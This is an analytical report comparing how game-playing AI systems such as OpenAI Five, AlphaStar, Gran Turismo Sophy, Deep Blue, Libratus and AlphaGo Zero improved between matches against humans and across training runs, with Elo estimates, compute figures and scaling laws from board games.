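
OpenAI (2019) reports that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. That win rate corresponds to a gain of 1,200 Elo points in 233 days, or about 157 a month. Rounding alone allows for a range of 148 to 173 points a month, since any win rate from 99.85% to 99.95% would appear as 99.9%. OpenAI does not say how many games it ran.

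The larger problem, which OpenAI gives in a footnote, is that the two versions played on the then-current release of Dota 2, and only the newer one had trained on it. In the more than seven months since August, Valve had changed the map, the items and some of the heroes' abilities. OpenAI had no other way to compare the versions, and it has not estimated how many of the 1,200 points came from the older version's handicap.

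The handicap should count in estimating whether the August version could have beaten OG in April, but 157 points a month is probably too high as a measure of how much better the system had become at Dota. The results against human players can't be used to correct that rate, because they are compatible with a total gain of 1,200 points and with one less than half that size. AlphaGo gained 119 points a month before it played Lee Sedol, but the difference between the two rates is too small to mean much given the bias in the Dota figure.

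### Reconciling the compute figures

OpenAI attributed its win over OG to "8x more training compute" than at The International. It measures this in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is 10^15 operations a second for a day. The published figures are:

| System | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| One-against-one program, 2017 | 8 |
| OpenAI Five, 6 June 2018 | 11 |
| OpenAI Five, 5 August 2018 | 35 |
| OpenAI Five, 13 April 2019 | 770 ± 50 |
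| OpenAI Five, 22 April 2019 | 820 ± 50 |

In its announcement two days after the OG match, OpenAI rounds the total to 800 petaflop/s-days. That is about 23 times the figure for the Benchmark, which took place 17 days before The International. The claimed eightfold increase implies a total of about 100 petaflop/s-days by The International, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for the version that lost there.

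The system would have had to use about 65 petaflop/s-days between the Benchmark and The International, or nearly four a day. It had averaged about 0.6 a day before the Benchmark, if training began on 9 June as OpenAI said at the time. A sixfold increase is possible. The system trained on 256 GPUs in June 2018, while Berner and colleagues report that the main run used between 480 and 1,536 just to update the network. OpenAI also says that by The International it had already given this system most of the project's computing power, and that afterwards it could only train for longer.

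Part of the discrepancy may also come from how OpenAI counted. Berner and colleagues date the start of the run to 30 June, three weeks later than the earlier account. Their total leaves out work before the last restart, and they advise taking it "with a large grain of salt". It also covers only the machines that update the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. The ratio of eight is therefore rough, though the direction of the difference is clear.

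OpenAI Five's practice grew less than its computation. It had played about 10,000 years of Dota by The International and 45,000 by the OG match, a factor of 4.5. The team enlarged the network three days after OpenAI Five's second loss, so each practice game then required more computation.

The training was also unevenly spread over the months. The dated iteration counts in Berner and colleagues' list of changes show that the system completed about 129,000 training iterations between 26 August and 5 April, 87% of them before 20 December. Although the iterations were not all the same size and the team discarded some work when changes failed, the version that played OG seems to have done most of its additional training in the first four months of the window.

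Eight times the computation is three doublings, so the gain, taken at face value, is 400 Elo points per doubling. OpenAI calls the increase in computation the major change, but the same list has 13 dated changes to the game, the network or its inputs after The International. Some gave the system new information or let it control an action that hand-written rules had handled. OpenAI later trained a new network under the final rules in an experiment called Rerun, which gives a cleaner measure of what training adds.

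### Carrying a trained network across changes

Valve updated Dota 2 about every two weeks, and OpenAI Five could keep training through these updates only because of "surgery", a set of methods for adapting a partly trained model to changes. The method used depended on the kind of change.

The simplest case is a new input, such as the time until a certain monster returns. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its old inputs x by a table of weights W. The team adds the new inputs z with weights of zero:

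y = Wx + 0·z = Wx

The enlarged network gives exactly the same output as before, so it plays just as well. Training then moves the new weights away from zero if the information is useful.

The team added units inside the network with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the new units did not affect later layers at first. This did not work when the team doubled the network's main layer in August 2018, because the units in that layer feed back into one another. With zero weights, the new units would all have stayed identical. The team instead used small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the TrueSkill rating.

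Rule changes needed a different method, because no setting of the weights could prepare the network for an item it had never encountered. Where possible, the team introduced the change in a small share of practice games and slowly raised that share to 100%. If the network's rating fell, the team went back and raised the share more slowly. The team learned the value of this approach when it first let the network control buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for gold. The network used buyback badly at first, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player used it badly, and its overall skill dropped.

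The team could not easily remove anything through surgery, so the network kept receiving obsolete inputs, which the team set to fixed values. Some attempts at surgery failed, and the team had to undo them.

Surgery mattered most when OpenAI Five switched to Dota 2 version 7.21, eight days before the match with OG. The team could spend those days adapting a system that was already very strong. A late rule change is therefore a smaller setback than one might expect from the few days of practice, provided most of the old skill still applies.

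### The heroes that were not ready

OpenAI also tried to expand the pool of heroes before the OG match. Training had slowed very little when the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18, and OpenAI expected the same from adding more. After The International, the team spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25.

The system's play with the new heroes reached about 5,000 MMR, roughly the 95th percentile of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before April. OpenAI played OG with 17 heroes, one fewer than at the Benchmark, because it had removed the hero Lich after a game update substantially changed his abilities.

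In 2017 the one-against-one program took eight days to go from beating a 3,000-MMR tester to first beating a 7,500-MMR one. The results with the new heroes show that a system at a similar level can also be months from professional play. During the same period, the system's play with the older heroes improved enough to reach the 99.9% win rate.

OpenAI did not have time to find out why the 25-hero system fell short. It suggested that the network might be too small, that opponents in the practice games might need to be better matched, or that the system might need longer to learn new heroes when its opponents had already mastered theirs. The number of heroes alone seems an unlikely cause. In a small experiment reported by Berner and colleagues, networks trained from the start with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than those trained with 17. But the experiment covered only early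 training, and its networks never came near the skill level at which the 25-hero system had trouble.

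## Repeat matches in StarCraft II, racing, chess, poker and Go

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions the following April. Several other systems have faced leading players twice, in some cases the same players. Repeat matches measure progress against people, so they avoid the inflated ratings that come from games between versions of one program.

But most of these matches consist of a handful of games. A program that plays five games when it is 100 Elo points behind its opponent, then gains 200 points and plays five more, still has about a 27% chance of doing no better the second time. Human players also learn between matches, and sometimes during them, which hides part of the program's gain. Organisers also tend to change the rules, the interface or the opponents, often because people complained about the first match.

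### AlphaStar's two sweeps

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's base. Players act continuously instead of taking turns, and see only what is near their own units. They choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with its own units, and most professionals specialise in one.

On 3 November 2018, at a convention held by StarCraft II's publisher, the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals showed videos of its system AlphaStar learning to beat the game's hardest built-in opponent. Asked whether it could play people that day, he said it was "still a bit early in the research". *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates AlphaStar's first match against a professional to 12 December, 39 days after the convention. AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0, and a week later it beat Grzegorz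 Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019.

MaNa was a much harder opponent than TLO. AlphaStar had learned to play only Protoss against Protoss, so TLO, who normally plays Zerg, played Protoss instead. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the two results, TLO's Protoss was good enough for Grandmaster, the game's top league, while MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. StarCraft II rates players by MMR, which works much like Elo but on a different scale. A chart in the announcement seems to show TLO's Protoss rating at about 5,500 and MaNa's at nearly 7,000.

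AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. DeepMind then entered copies of it in a league, where they improved by playing one another. New agents branched off from existing ones, and each had its own objective, such as beating a particular rival or winning with a certain type of unit. The league ran for 14 days, so it had probably not started when Vinyals spoke in November.

### What the extra week added

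DeepMind says it trained the agents for an additional week between the two matches. Korzekwa notes that it is unclear how much of that week the agents spent training. The chart seems to place the match with TLO around day 9 of the league and the match with MaNa near the end, which would leave about five days of training between them.

AlphaStar won every game in both matches, so the results don't show how much it improved between them. The 12 December version may have been only slightly better than TLO, which would mean AlphaStar improved enormously in a week, or it may already have been good enough to beat MaNa.

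Korzekwa compiled results from another of DeepMind's charts, in which the agents that beat MaNa won 94% of their training games against the agents that beat TLO. This gives an estimated gain of 478 Elo points in a week, about four times what AlphaGo gained per month before it played Lee Sedol.

The true gain against people was probably smaller, because the later agents had practised against the earlier ones. DeepMind's first estimate of AlphaGo's gain shrank by more than half once the researchers included results against people. The same correction would leave AlphaStar with a gain of about 200 points. AlphaStar was also at a stage where progress is fast. DeepMind estimated the agents that had only imitated people at around 3,000 MMR, and the best agents passed 7,000 within the two weeks.

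If AlphaStar was 500 points stronger than MaNa by 19 December, the version from a week earlier would probably have beaten him too. If AlphaStar was only slightly stronger, the earlier version would probably have lost.

### MaNa's win in January

MaNa played one more game on 24 January 2019, during the broadcast in which DeepMind revealed the earlier results, and he won. In December AlphaStar had received information about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas people see one part of the map at a time and have to move the camera. In the January game MaNa faced a new agent that also had to move the camera, which DeepMind had trained for seven days.

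*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a large army of immortals, which are strong against the stalkers AlphaStar had built. MaNa had kept AlphaStar busy by flying two immortals in and out of its base in a transport. AlphaStar's army chased the transport back and forth and never split up to trap it, which gave MaNa time to prepare his attack. In the comments, one reader thought AlphaStar had been ahead until then.

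No such problem was apparent from the new agent's rating, which exceeded 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard and was almost as high as that of a similar agent without the camera restriction. But even an accurate rating of about 7,000 would have given it only a roughly even chance against MaNa, who was near 7,000 himself, so a single loss is not surprising. If all eleven agents that played the two professionals had been equally likely to lose, the chance that the only loss came in the camera game would have been 1 in 11.

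There are still good reasons to doubt the rating, which came from games against other agents. If none of them harassed the agent's base as MaNa did, a poor response to that tactic would not have lowered its rating. Readers of the community site argued about this on the day. One dismissed the effect of the camera as only about 200 points by DeepMind's estimate. Another replied that the estimate came from the internal league and that the agent had never earned such a rating against people.

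A later experiment supports the figure of 200 points for the camera restriction alone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) tested agents trained only to imitate people. Against a strong built-in opponent, these agents won 96% of games without the camera restriction and 87% with it, a difference of about 220 Elo points. The effect may be larger against a person who attacks in two places at once.

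Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the difficulty of controlling the camera, too little training, and flaws the agents had all along. He thinks the first two mattered most. The January agent seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their games to the ones that beat MaNa.

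But he finds the third explanation hard to dismiss, because later versions that played the public made similar mistakes. In December MaNa faced a different agent in every game, so he had little chance to find a weakness and use it again. By January he had played five games and had 36 days to think about them, while the new agent had practised against DeepMind's league. The December sweep may therefore have made AlphaStar look more robust than it was.

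### Grandmaster level in October

In July 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would next play anonymously on the game's European ladder, against ordinary players who had agreed that they might face it. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar*, from 30 October 2019, reports that the system now played all three races on the standard maps, saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

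The action limit addressed a common complaint about the December matches. Korzekwa found 14 occasions on which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat, with perfect accuracy. The professionals he studied mostly peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. DeepMind had argued that AlphaStar won through better strategy rather than faster clicking, but Korzekwa thought its speed probably decided the matches.

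DeepMind also trained a new league, starting only from agents trained to imitate human players. The previous league had built on agents from earlier experiments, so the December results took more than its 14 days of training. The new league included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In a smaller experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 Elo points.

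Vinyals and colleagues tested three saved versions from this run against people. The ratings below are averages over the three races.

| Version | League training | MMR | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 3,699 | Top 16% |
| Mid | 27 days | About 5,500 or more | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | 6,053 | Top 0.15% |

The paper gives only a percentile for the middle version, so the rating here is the one that matches that percentile in the paper's other results. On these figures, AlphaStar gained at least 67 points a day over the first 27 days and no more than about 32 a day over the last 17, so its progress slowed by at least half. The ratings are rough because AlphaStar played only 30 to 60 games with each race at each stage, but its opponents did not know they were facing a program.

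AlphaStar's best race in October was still Protoss, at 6,275 MMR, about 700 points below MaNa's rating on the earlier chart. If MMR worked exactly like Elo, that gap would give AlphaStar less than a 2% chance of winning a game against him, though an earlier version had beaten him five times in a row. Korzekwa, writing in September about games that players had shared, doubted that the ladder version would be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

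So AlphaStar's results against leading professionals probably would have been worse in October 2019 than in December 2018, despite ten more months of work. But DeepMind had given it a harder version of the game and taken away its advantages in speed and vision, so the system may still have been improving. The ladder test also left one of the questions from January open. Vinyals and colleagues note that it does not directly measure how well AlphaStar performs when the same person plays it repeatedly.

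### Gran Turismo Sophy

The conditions changed much less for Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's system for driving in the PlayStation racing simulation Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a match on 2 July 2021 and a rematch on 21 October. In both, four Sophy cars raced against four of the world's best players on three tracks. The eight finishers earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in finishing order, and the last race counted double.

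The human team won 86–70 in July. Sophy won 104–52 in October and took the first two places in every race.

If the teams were equally good and every finishing order were equally likely, each would average 78 points and would usually score within 10 or 11 points of that. Sophy's 70 in July is within this range, so it may already have been about as good as the human team. Its 104 in October is far outside the range. This model leaves out collisions that ruin the race for several cars at once, but luck alone is still unlikely to explain the October result.

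In July, Sophy was already faster than people on a clear track but had difficulty with traffic. In Sony's time trials that month, it beat three top drivers by 0.2 seconds a lap on one track and by more than 1.5 seconds on each of the others.

J. Christian Gerdes, who works on full-size automated race cars, reviewed Sony's paper for *Nature* before the rematch. In his report, which is in the journal's *Peer Review File*, he pointed to a July race in which three Sophy cars bunched together and fell behind the leaders until one broke away. He suspected they had lost time on badly timed attempts to pass. Training rewarded a pass over a short period, so Sophy had little reason to follow another car and wait for a better opportunity, as an experienced driver would.

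After studying the July races, Sony enlarged Sophy's network, changed the training routine, adjusted some of the inputs and rewards, and improved the set of opponents Sophy practised against. In July, Sophy had needed one network to drive fast alone and another to race in traffic. The researchers told the referees that after these changes a single network could do both, except at the start of the race at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track.

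The choice of practice opponents was important because self-play worked badly for Sophy. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. A version that had raced only against copies of itself would be unprepared for this, and would hit the car in front and receive a penalty. Sony therefore mixed in older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. It had to balance the mix carefully, because Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the built-in drivers and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent.

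Wurman and colleagues report that training a network to race in traffic took 7 to 12 days. Sony had time for at least nine full training runs in a row in the 111 days between the matches. The company also tested thousands of saved networks to choose the one that would race. So the improvement reflects repeated attempts, informed by what had gone wrong in July, rather than 111 days of continuous training.

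Some referees thought Sophy had an unfair advantage because it could react without a human delay. The researchers answered that people had advantages too, such as smoother control of the car. The dispute matters for any claim that Sophy drives better than people, but less for measuring improvement, since Sophy raced without an added delay both times. Sony has since made the system available to more people, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists Sophy 2.1 as an opponent in some custom races in Gran Turismo 7.

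### Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Its share of the points rose from 33% to 58%, which corresponds to about 180 Elo points in a little over 14 months. But each match had only six games, so luck could easily produce a swing of that size.

The changes to Deep Blue are better evidence that it improved. It relied on search, using chips that IBM had designed to generate and evaluate positions. Between the matches IBM redesigned the chips and increased their number from 216 to 480. The new chips could recognise more than 8,000 features of a position, up from about 6,400. IBM added some of the features because of problems it had seen in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The machine's search speed rose from 50–100 million positions a second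 to an average of 126 million.

Deep Blue improved through this engineering work rather than self-play, so another year alone would not have made it stronger. Its training window was long because designing and testing new chips takes time.

Kasparov adapted as well. In 1996 he lost the first game, then won three and drew two. In 1997 he chose unusual openings to avoid positions the computer had been prepared for. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts later judged a draw, and he lost the last game in 19 moves after a mistake in the opening. IBM could adjust the program between games, while Kasparov had no games by the new version to study before the match. The result therefore depended partly on how well each side had prepared for the other.

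### Polaris, Claudico and Libratus

Luck is a bigger problem in poker, but researchers have found ways to reduce it. The University of Alberta's program Polaris played limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix bet sizes. In July 2007 it faced two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, who sat in separate rooms. Polaris played Eslami with the cards Laak held in the other room, and Eslami got the cards Polaris held against Laak, so neither side could win just by getting better cards overall. Polaris won one session, drew one and lost two.

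A new version played a larger team of professionals in July 2008. It won three sessions, lost two and drew one. The researchers had improved its basic strategies and enabled it to recognise an opponent's style and switch to a suitable strategy. But the opponents were different, and a different result in one session would have reversed the outcome of either match.

The next pair of matches, in no-limit hold'em, gives much stronger evidence. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so there are far more situations to prepare for. Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico lost to four professionals in April and May 2015. In January 2017 the university's next program, Libratus, beat four professionals, two of whom had also played Claudico.

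Claudico lost about 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand). That loss was not statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Libratus won nearly 15 per 100 over 120,000 hands. If the two sides were equally strong, luck would produce a result like that about once in 5,000 matches of that length. The AI's result improved by about 24 big blinds per 100 hands in 20 months.

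Libratus was a new program, not Claudico with more training. It used about 15 million processor-hours, compared with two or three million for Claudico. It also computed more of its strategy during play, starting in the third of the four betting rounds, while Claudico started in the last. In tests against a leading poker program from 2016, Libratus roughly broke even when it used only the strategy it had computed in advance, and won clearly when it also computed during play.

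### Repairs overnight

Libratus also improved during its 20-day match. No-limit poker is too large to solve completely, so Libratus's developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had it solve a simplified version that allowed only certain bet sizes. If a person made a different bet early in a hand, Libratus treated it as one of the allowed sizes. The professionals looked for bets where this approximation worked badly.

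Each night, a part of the program called the self-improver repaired some of these weak points in the following steps:

1. It collected the early bets that the professionals had made and that were missing from the simplified game.
2. It ranked them by how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from the nearest size it knew.
3. It added the most important ones, about three a night, and used a supercomputer to calculate how to respond.
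4. It put the new responses into the strategy that Libratus used the next day.

Libratus had less than a day to train each repair. It used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill first, not to predict what a particular player would do or exploit that player's mistakes.

The professionals were also working at night, comparing notes on what they had found. They nearly drew level in the first week, then fell steadily further behind, and said that weaknesses they found one day were often gone the next. This fits the idea that the repairs helped. But Brown and Sandholm did not run a second match without the self-improver for comparison, and the professionals may have become tired or taken more risks to recover their losses, so it is not known how much of the final margin came from the repairs.

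By contrast, MaNa beat AlphaStar by finding a weakness during a game, and the agent had no way to correct it before the game ended.

### DeepZenGo's deadline

On 1 March 2016, eight days before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the media company Dwango and the developers of the Japanese Go program Zen launched the DeepZenGo project and announced their goal of matching AlphaGo within six months to a year.

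In November 2016 DeepZenGo lost 2–1 to Cho Chikun, who was 60 and one of the most successful players in Japanese history. In March 2017 it played one game against each of three leading professionals, losing to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan of South Korea and beating Iyama Yuta of Japan. It won one game in three both times, but the opponents in March were stronger, so DeepZenGo had probably improved in the four months between.

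Whether DeepZenGo met its goal is harder to judge, partly because AlphaGo kept improving. On the day of the announcement, the public knew only the version that had beaten Fan Hui. If the three professionals were about as strong as Lee, that version would have had roughly a 19% chance of winning at least one of the three games, and the much stronger version that beat Lee would have had a 23% chance of winning no more than one. DeepZenGo's result is therefore compatible with either level. By the time it played, DeepMind had a still stronger version, AlphaGo Master.

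### The repeat matches compared

The intervals below run from the end of one match to the start of the next. Scores give the system's result first.

| System | Interval | Change in result | Changes to the system | Changes to the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 7 days | 5–0 against TLO, then 5–0 against MaNa | Up to a week more league training | Stronger opponent, playing his own race |
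| AlphaStar, December 2018 to January 2019 | 36 days | 5–0, then 0–1 against MaNa | New agent, trained for 7 days | Camera restriction; MaNa had experience of AlphaStar |
| AlphaStar, January to October 2019 | About 9 months, to publication | 0–1 against MaNa, then 61 wins in 90 ladder games | New 44-day league with exploiters | Stricter action limit, three races, anonymous games against ladder players |
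| Gran Turismo Sophy, 2021 | 111 days | 70–86, then 104–52 | Larger network, new training routine and practice opponents | Few: same tracks and scoring |
| Deep Blue, 1996 to 1997 | 441 days | 2–4, then 3½–2½ | More than twice as many chips, redesigned with more chess knowledge | Same opponent, who had no games by the new version to study |
| Polaris, 2007 to 2008 | About 11 months | 1 win, 2 losses, 1 draw; then 3 wins, 2 losses, 1 draw | Better strategies, able to switch between them | Different and more numerous opponents |
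| Claudico to Libratus, 2015 to 2017 | About 20 months | −9, then +15 big blinds per 100 hands | New program, more computation, more calculation during play | Two of four opponents changed; longer match |
| Libratus, during its 2017 match | Overnight | No separate measurement | About three new bet sizes a night | Opponents also compared notes each night |
| DeepZenGo, 2016 to 2017 | About 4 months | 1–2 against Cho, then 1–2 against three leading professionals | Continued development | Much stronger opponents, one game each |

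## Controlled training runs: how strength grows with time and compute

Gran Turismo Sophy drove much better in October 2021 than in July, but Sony changed the system's network, training routine and practice opponents in between. The races therefore can't show how much of the gain came from training alone. The AlphaGo and Dota 2 matches have the same problem. Developers can isolate the effect of training by keeping the learning algorithm, network and rules fixed throughout a run. Measuring the system's strength during the run also shows whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, which two matches can't show.

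### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. DeepMind started it from random play, gave it only the rules of Go, and let it train without human intervention. Its single network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v, between −1 and 1, of who will win. Silver and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. *Search.* Before each move of a practice game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play to a new position and has the network evaluate it. The search prefers moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
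2. *Choose a move.* The program turns the number of simulations that passed through each move into a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, because the search has looked at the replies.
3. *Finish the game.* The program plays both sides in this way and records the winner as z, which is +1 or −1.
4. *Learn.* The training software adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

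   loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when its move probabilities differed from those of the search. The third keeps the parameters small, which helps prevent overfitting.
5. *Test.* After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it replaces that network in the practice games.

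Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 30% and another 10%. The search finds a strong reply to the first move and ends up using 60% of its simulations on the second. Training then pushes the network's probability for the second move towards 60%. When a similar position comes up, the search starts with the better move and can use its simulations to examine what happens afterwards. This improves the search results, which gives the network better targets to train on.

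### The learning curve

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it won all 100 games it played against that version under the conditions of the Seoul match. With a lead of less than about 600 Elo points, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 100. So AlphaGo Zero probably gained at least 600 points in the second half of the run, about as much as AlphaGo had gained in the five months before it played Lee.

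DeepMind then started again from random play with a network twice as deep. This run lasted about 40 days and 29 million games and produced a program rated 5,185. If the 100–0 result is a fair guide to the three-day version's strength, the new program was rated at most about 840 points higher. Six times as many games and a larger network therefore added not much more than the second half of the three-day run may have added.

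Search accounted for about 2,130 points of the final program's rating. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated highest, scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, estimates that search adds around 2,000 points.

These hours are hard to turn into a general rate. DeepMind did not publish how many machines played the practice games, which Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) suspect in *ELF OpenGo* took the largest share of the computation. DeepMind had also used the network from a preliminary run to tune the search settings, and it tuned them again before the 40-day run. The three-day curve shows how much training adds once a developer has a good method, but it leaves out the time DeepMind spent finding that method.

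### What a change of method is worth

DeepMind's comparison of four networks instead changed the method and kept the training data the same. Switching to a residual network and using one network both to choose moves and to evaluate positions each added about 600 Elo points.

The second change made the network play better, even though it became slightly worse at predicting moves. This was partly because one network is faster to run than two. Silver and colleagues think the larger benefit came from learning both tasks together, which pushed the network towards patterns useful for both.

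These gains may understate the value of the new design, because all four networks learned from games that a strong program had already played. In a full training run, a better network would also produce better practice games, so its advantage could grow.

Changes to the training procedure can matter as much. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, skips the 400-game test and immediately uses each new network for practice. Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours with each procedure, and the AlphaZero-style network beat the AlphaGo Zero-style one 100–0.

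### OpenAI's Rerun

OpenAI ran a similar test, called Rerun, after OpenAI Five had beaten OG. OpenAI trained a new network from scratch, using the final version of the game, the final network design and the settings it had arrived at over the previous ten months.

Berner and colleagues report that Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of computation, about a fifth of the 770 ± 50 used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a lead of more than 675 Elo points, and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

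The paper dates Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but also says it took two months. The longer figure fits the paper's compute figures better. OpenAI Five used about 4.3 petaflop/s-days per day of training, on a set of machines that ranged from the size of Rerun's to about three times as large. Rerun would have needed 6 petaflop/s-days per day to finish in 25 days, but only 2.5 to finish in two months.

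Rerun needed less compute because it used what OpenAI had learned from training OpenAI Five. The original system spent part of its training on simplified rules, older releases of Dota 2 and settings that proved poor. Each time OpenAI carried the network over to a new design, the network also kept behaviour it had learned under the old one. Berner and colleagues found that the original network levelled off below the strength that a fresh network could reach. OpenAI could not have begun with Rerun, because it did not yet know which inputs, network and settings to use.

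Restarting training after each change would not have made sense either. The team estimates that 20 restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10.

The length of a training window is therefore a poor guide to what a developer can do in it. In two months, a team that has just found a method can train an entirely new and much stronger system, while a team still looking for one may make little progress.

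Adding machines speeds up training, but less than proportionally. In OpenAI's small-scale tests, training with batches of practice data the size of Rerun's, about eight times the baseline, reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast. Larger batches take proportionally more machines to produce and process, so the faster run used roughly three times as much computation to reach the same level. The tests covered only early training, and the team thought the benefit might increase later.

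### Independent replications in Go

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so other groups rebuilt them. Facebook's ELF OpenGo followed the published method closely. It used 2,000 GPUs to play practice games and reached superhuman strength after 9 days of a 16-day run. Tian and colleagues defined superhuman strength using an earlier prototype, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

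ELF OpenGo's progress was less smooth than AlphaGo Zero's. Its win rate against fixed opponents rose over the run but varied considerably between successive saved versions, and lowering the learning rate did not reduce this variation. The team chose its final version from before the end of the run. A developer preparing for a match can also choose among saved versions, so the one that plays may be stronger than a typical version from that week. An outsider who sees only one saved version could misjudge the trend.

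Better methods can substantially reduce the computation needed to train a strong program. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that the program KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs. KataGo won 239 games of a 400-game match in which both programs used equal amounts of search, a lead of about 69 Elo points.

| Run | Machines for practice games | Training time | Practice games | Total |
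|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Not published | 3 days | 4.9 million | Unknown |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Not published | 40 days | 29 million | Unknown |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | – | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days to the final version | About 20 million in the full run | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 4.2 million | 1.4 GPU-years |

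KataGo used about one-fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's GPU time. To find out why, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one technique each time. The last column shows how much longer training takes without each technique.

| Technique | Elo lost without it | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Searching most moves only briefly, to fit in more games | 87 | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 53 | 1.25× |
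| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 176 | 1.60× |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30× |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55× |

The most valuable technique trains the network on who ended up with each part of the board, as well as who won. This extra information from each game shows where the network's evaluation was wrong, which is hard to determine from a loss alone because any of a few hundred moves could be to blame.

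Multiplying the individual speedups from the six techniques makes training about nine times faster. Wu suspects the true figure is higher, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the tests ended. The rest of the fiftyfold difference may come from how the two teams built their systems.

KataGo's later training used far more compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) records 6,730 GPU-days for the program's third major run, about 13 times as many as for the 19-day run. It estimates that volunteers' computers had brought the total to at least 15,881 GPU-days by the time of the paper's experiments.

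### Scaling laws from small games

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates performance to resources such as computation. Runs on full-sized Go cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so researchers have mostly used smaller games.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions in total and had each pair play 1,024 games. For every amount of training computation, he then took the strongest version that any run had produced. On a board of width b, these best versions follow

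Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and a rating of zero means perfect play. The formula holds only between two flat stretches. With too little computation, the program plays no better than at random. With enough, it plays perfectly and cannot improve. On the 9×9 board, the rise begins at about 4 × 10¹² operations and ends at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

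Within that range, increasing the computation tenfold adds about 510 points, and doubling it adds about 154. Each step up in board size multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

The strength curve was smooth. Jones also found that results on smaller boards predicted results on larger ones well. That is encouraging for forecasting from experiments that use little compute, though he points out that Hex has unusually simple rules.

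Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They express the result as an expected score. If program A trained with C_A operations and program B with C_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + (C_B / C_A)^α)

This has the same form as the Elo formula. Setting the two equal gives

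Elo difference = 400 × α × log₁₀(C_A / C_B)

Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 for both games, so ten times the computation adds about 220 points. Jones's results correspond to an α of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros do not know why the figures differ so much. They suggest that the cause could be the games or the shape of the networks, since Jones made his larger networks deeper as well as wider.

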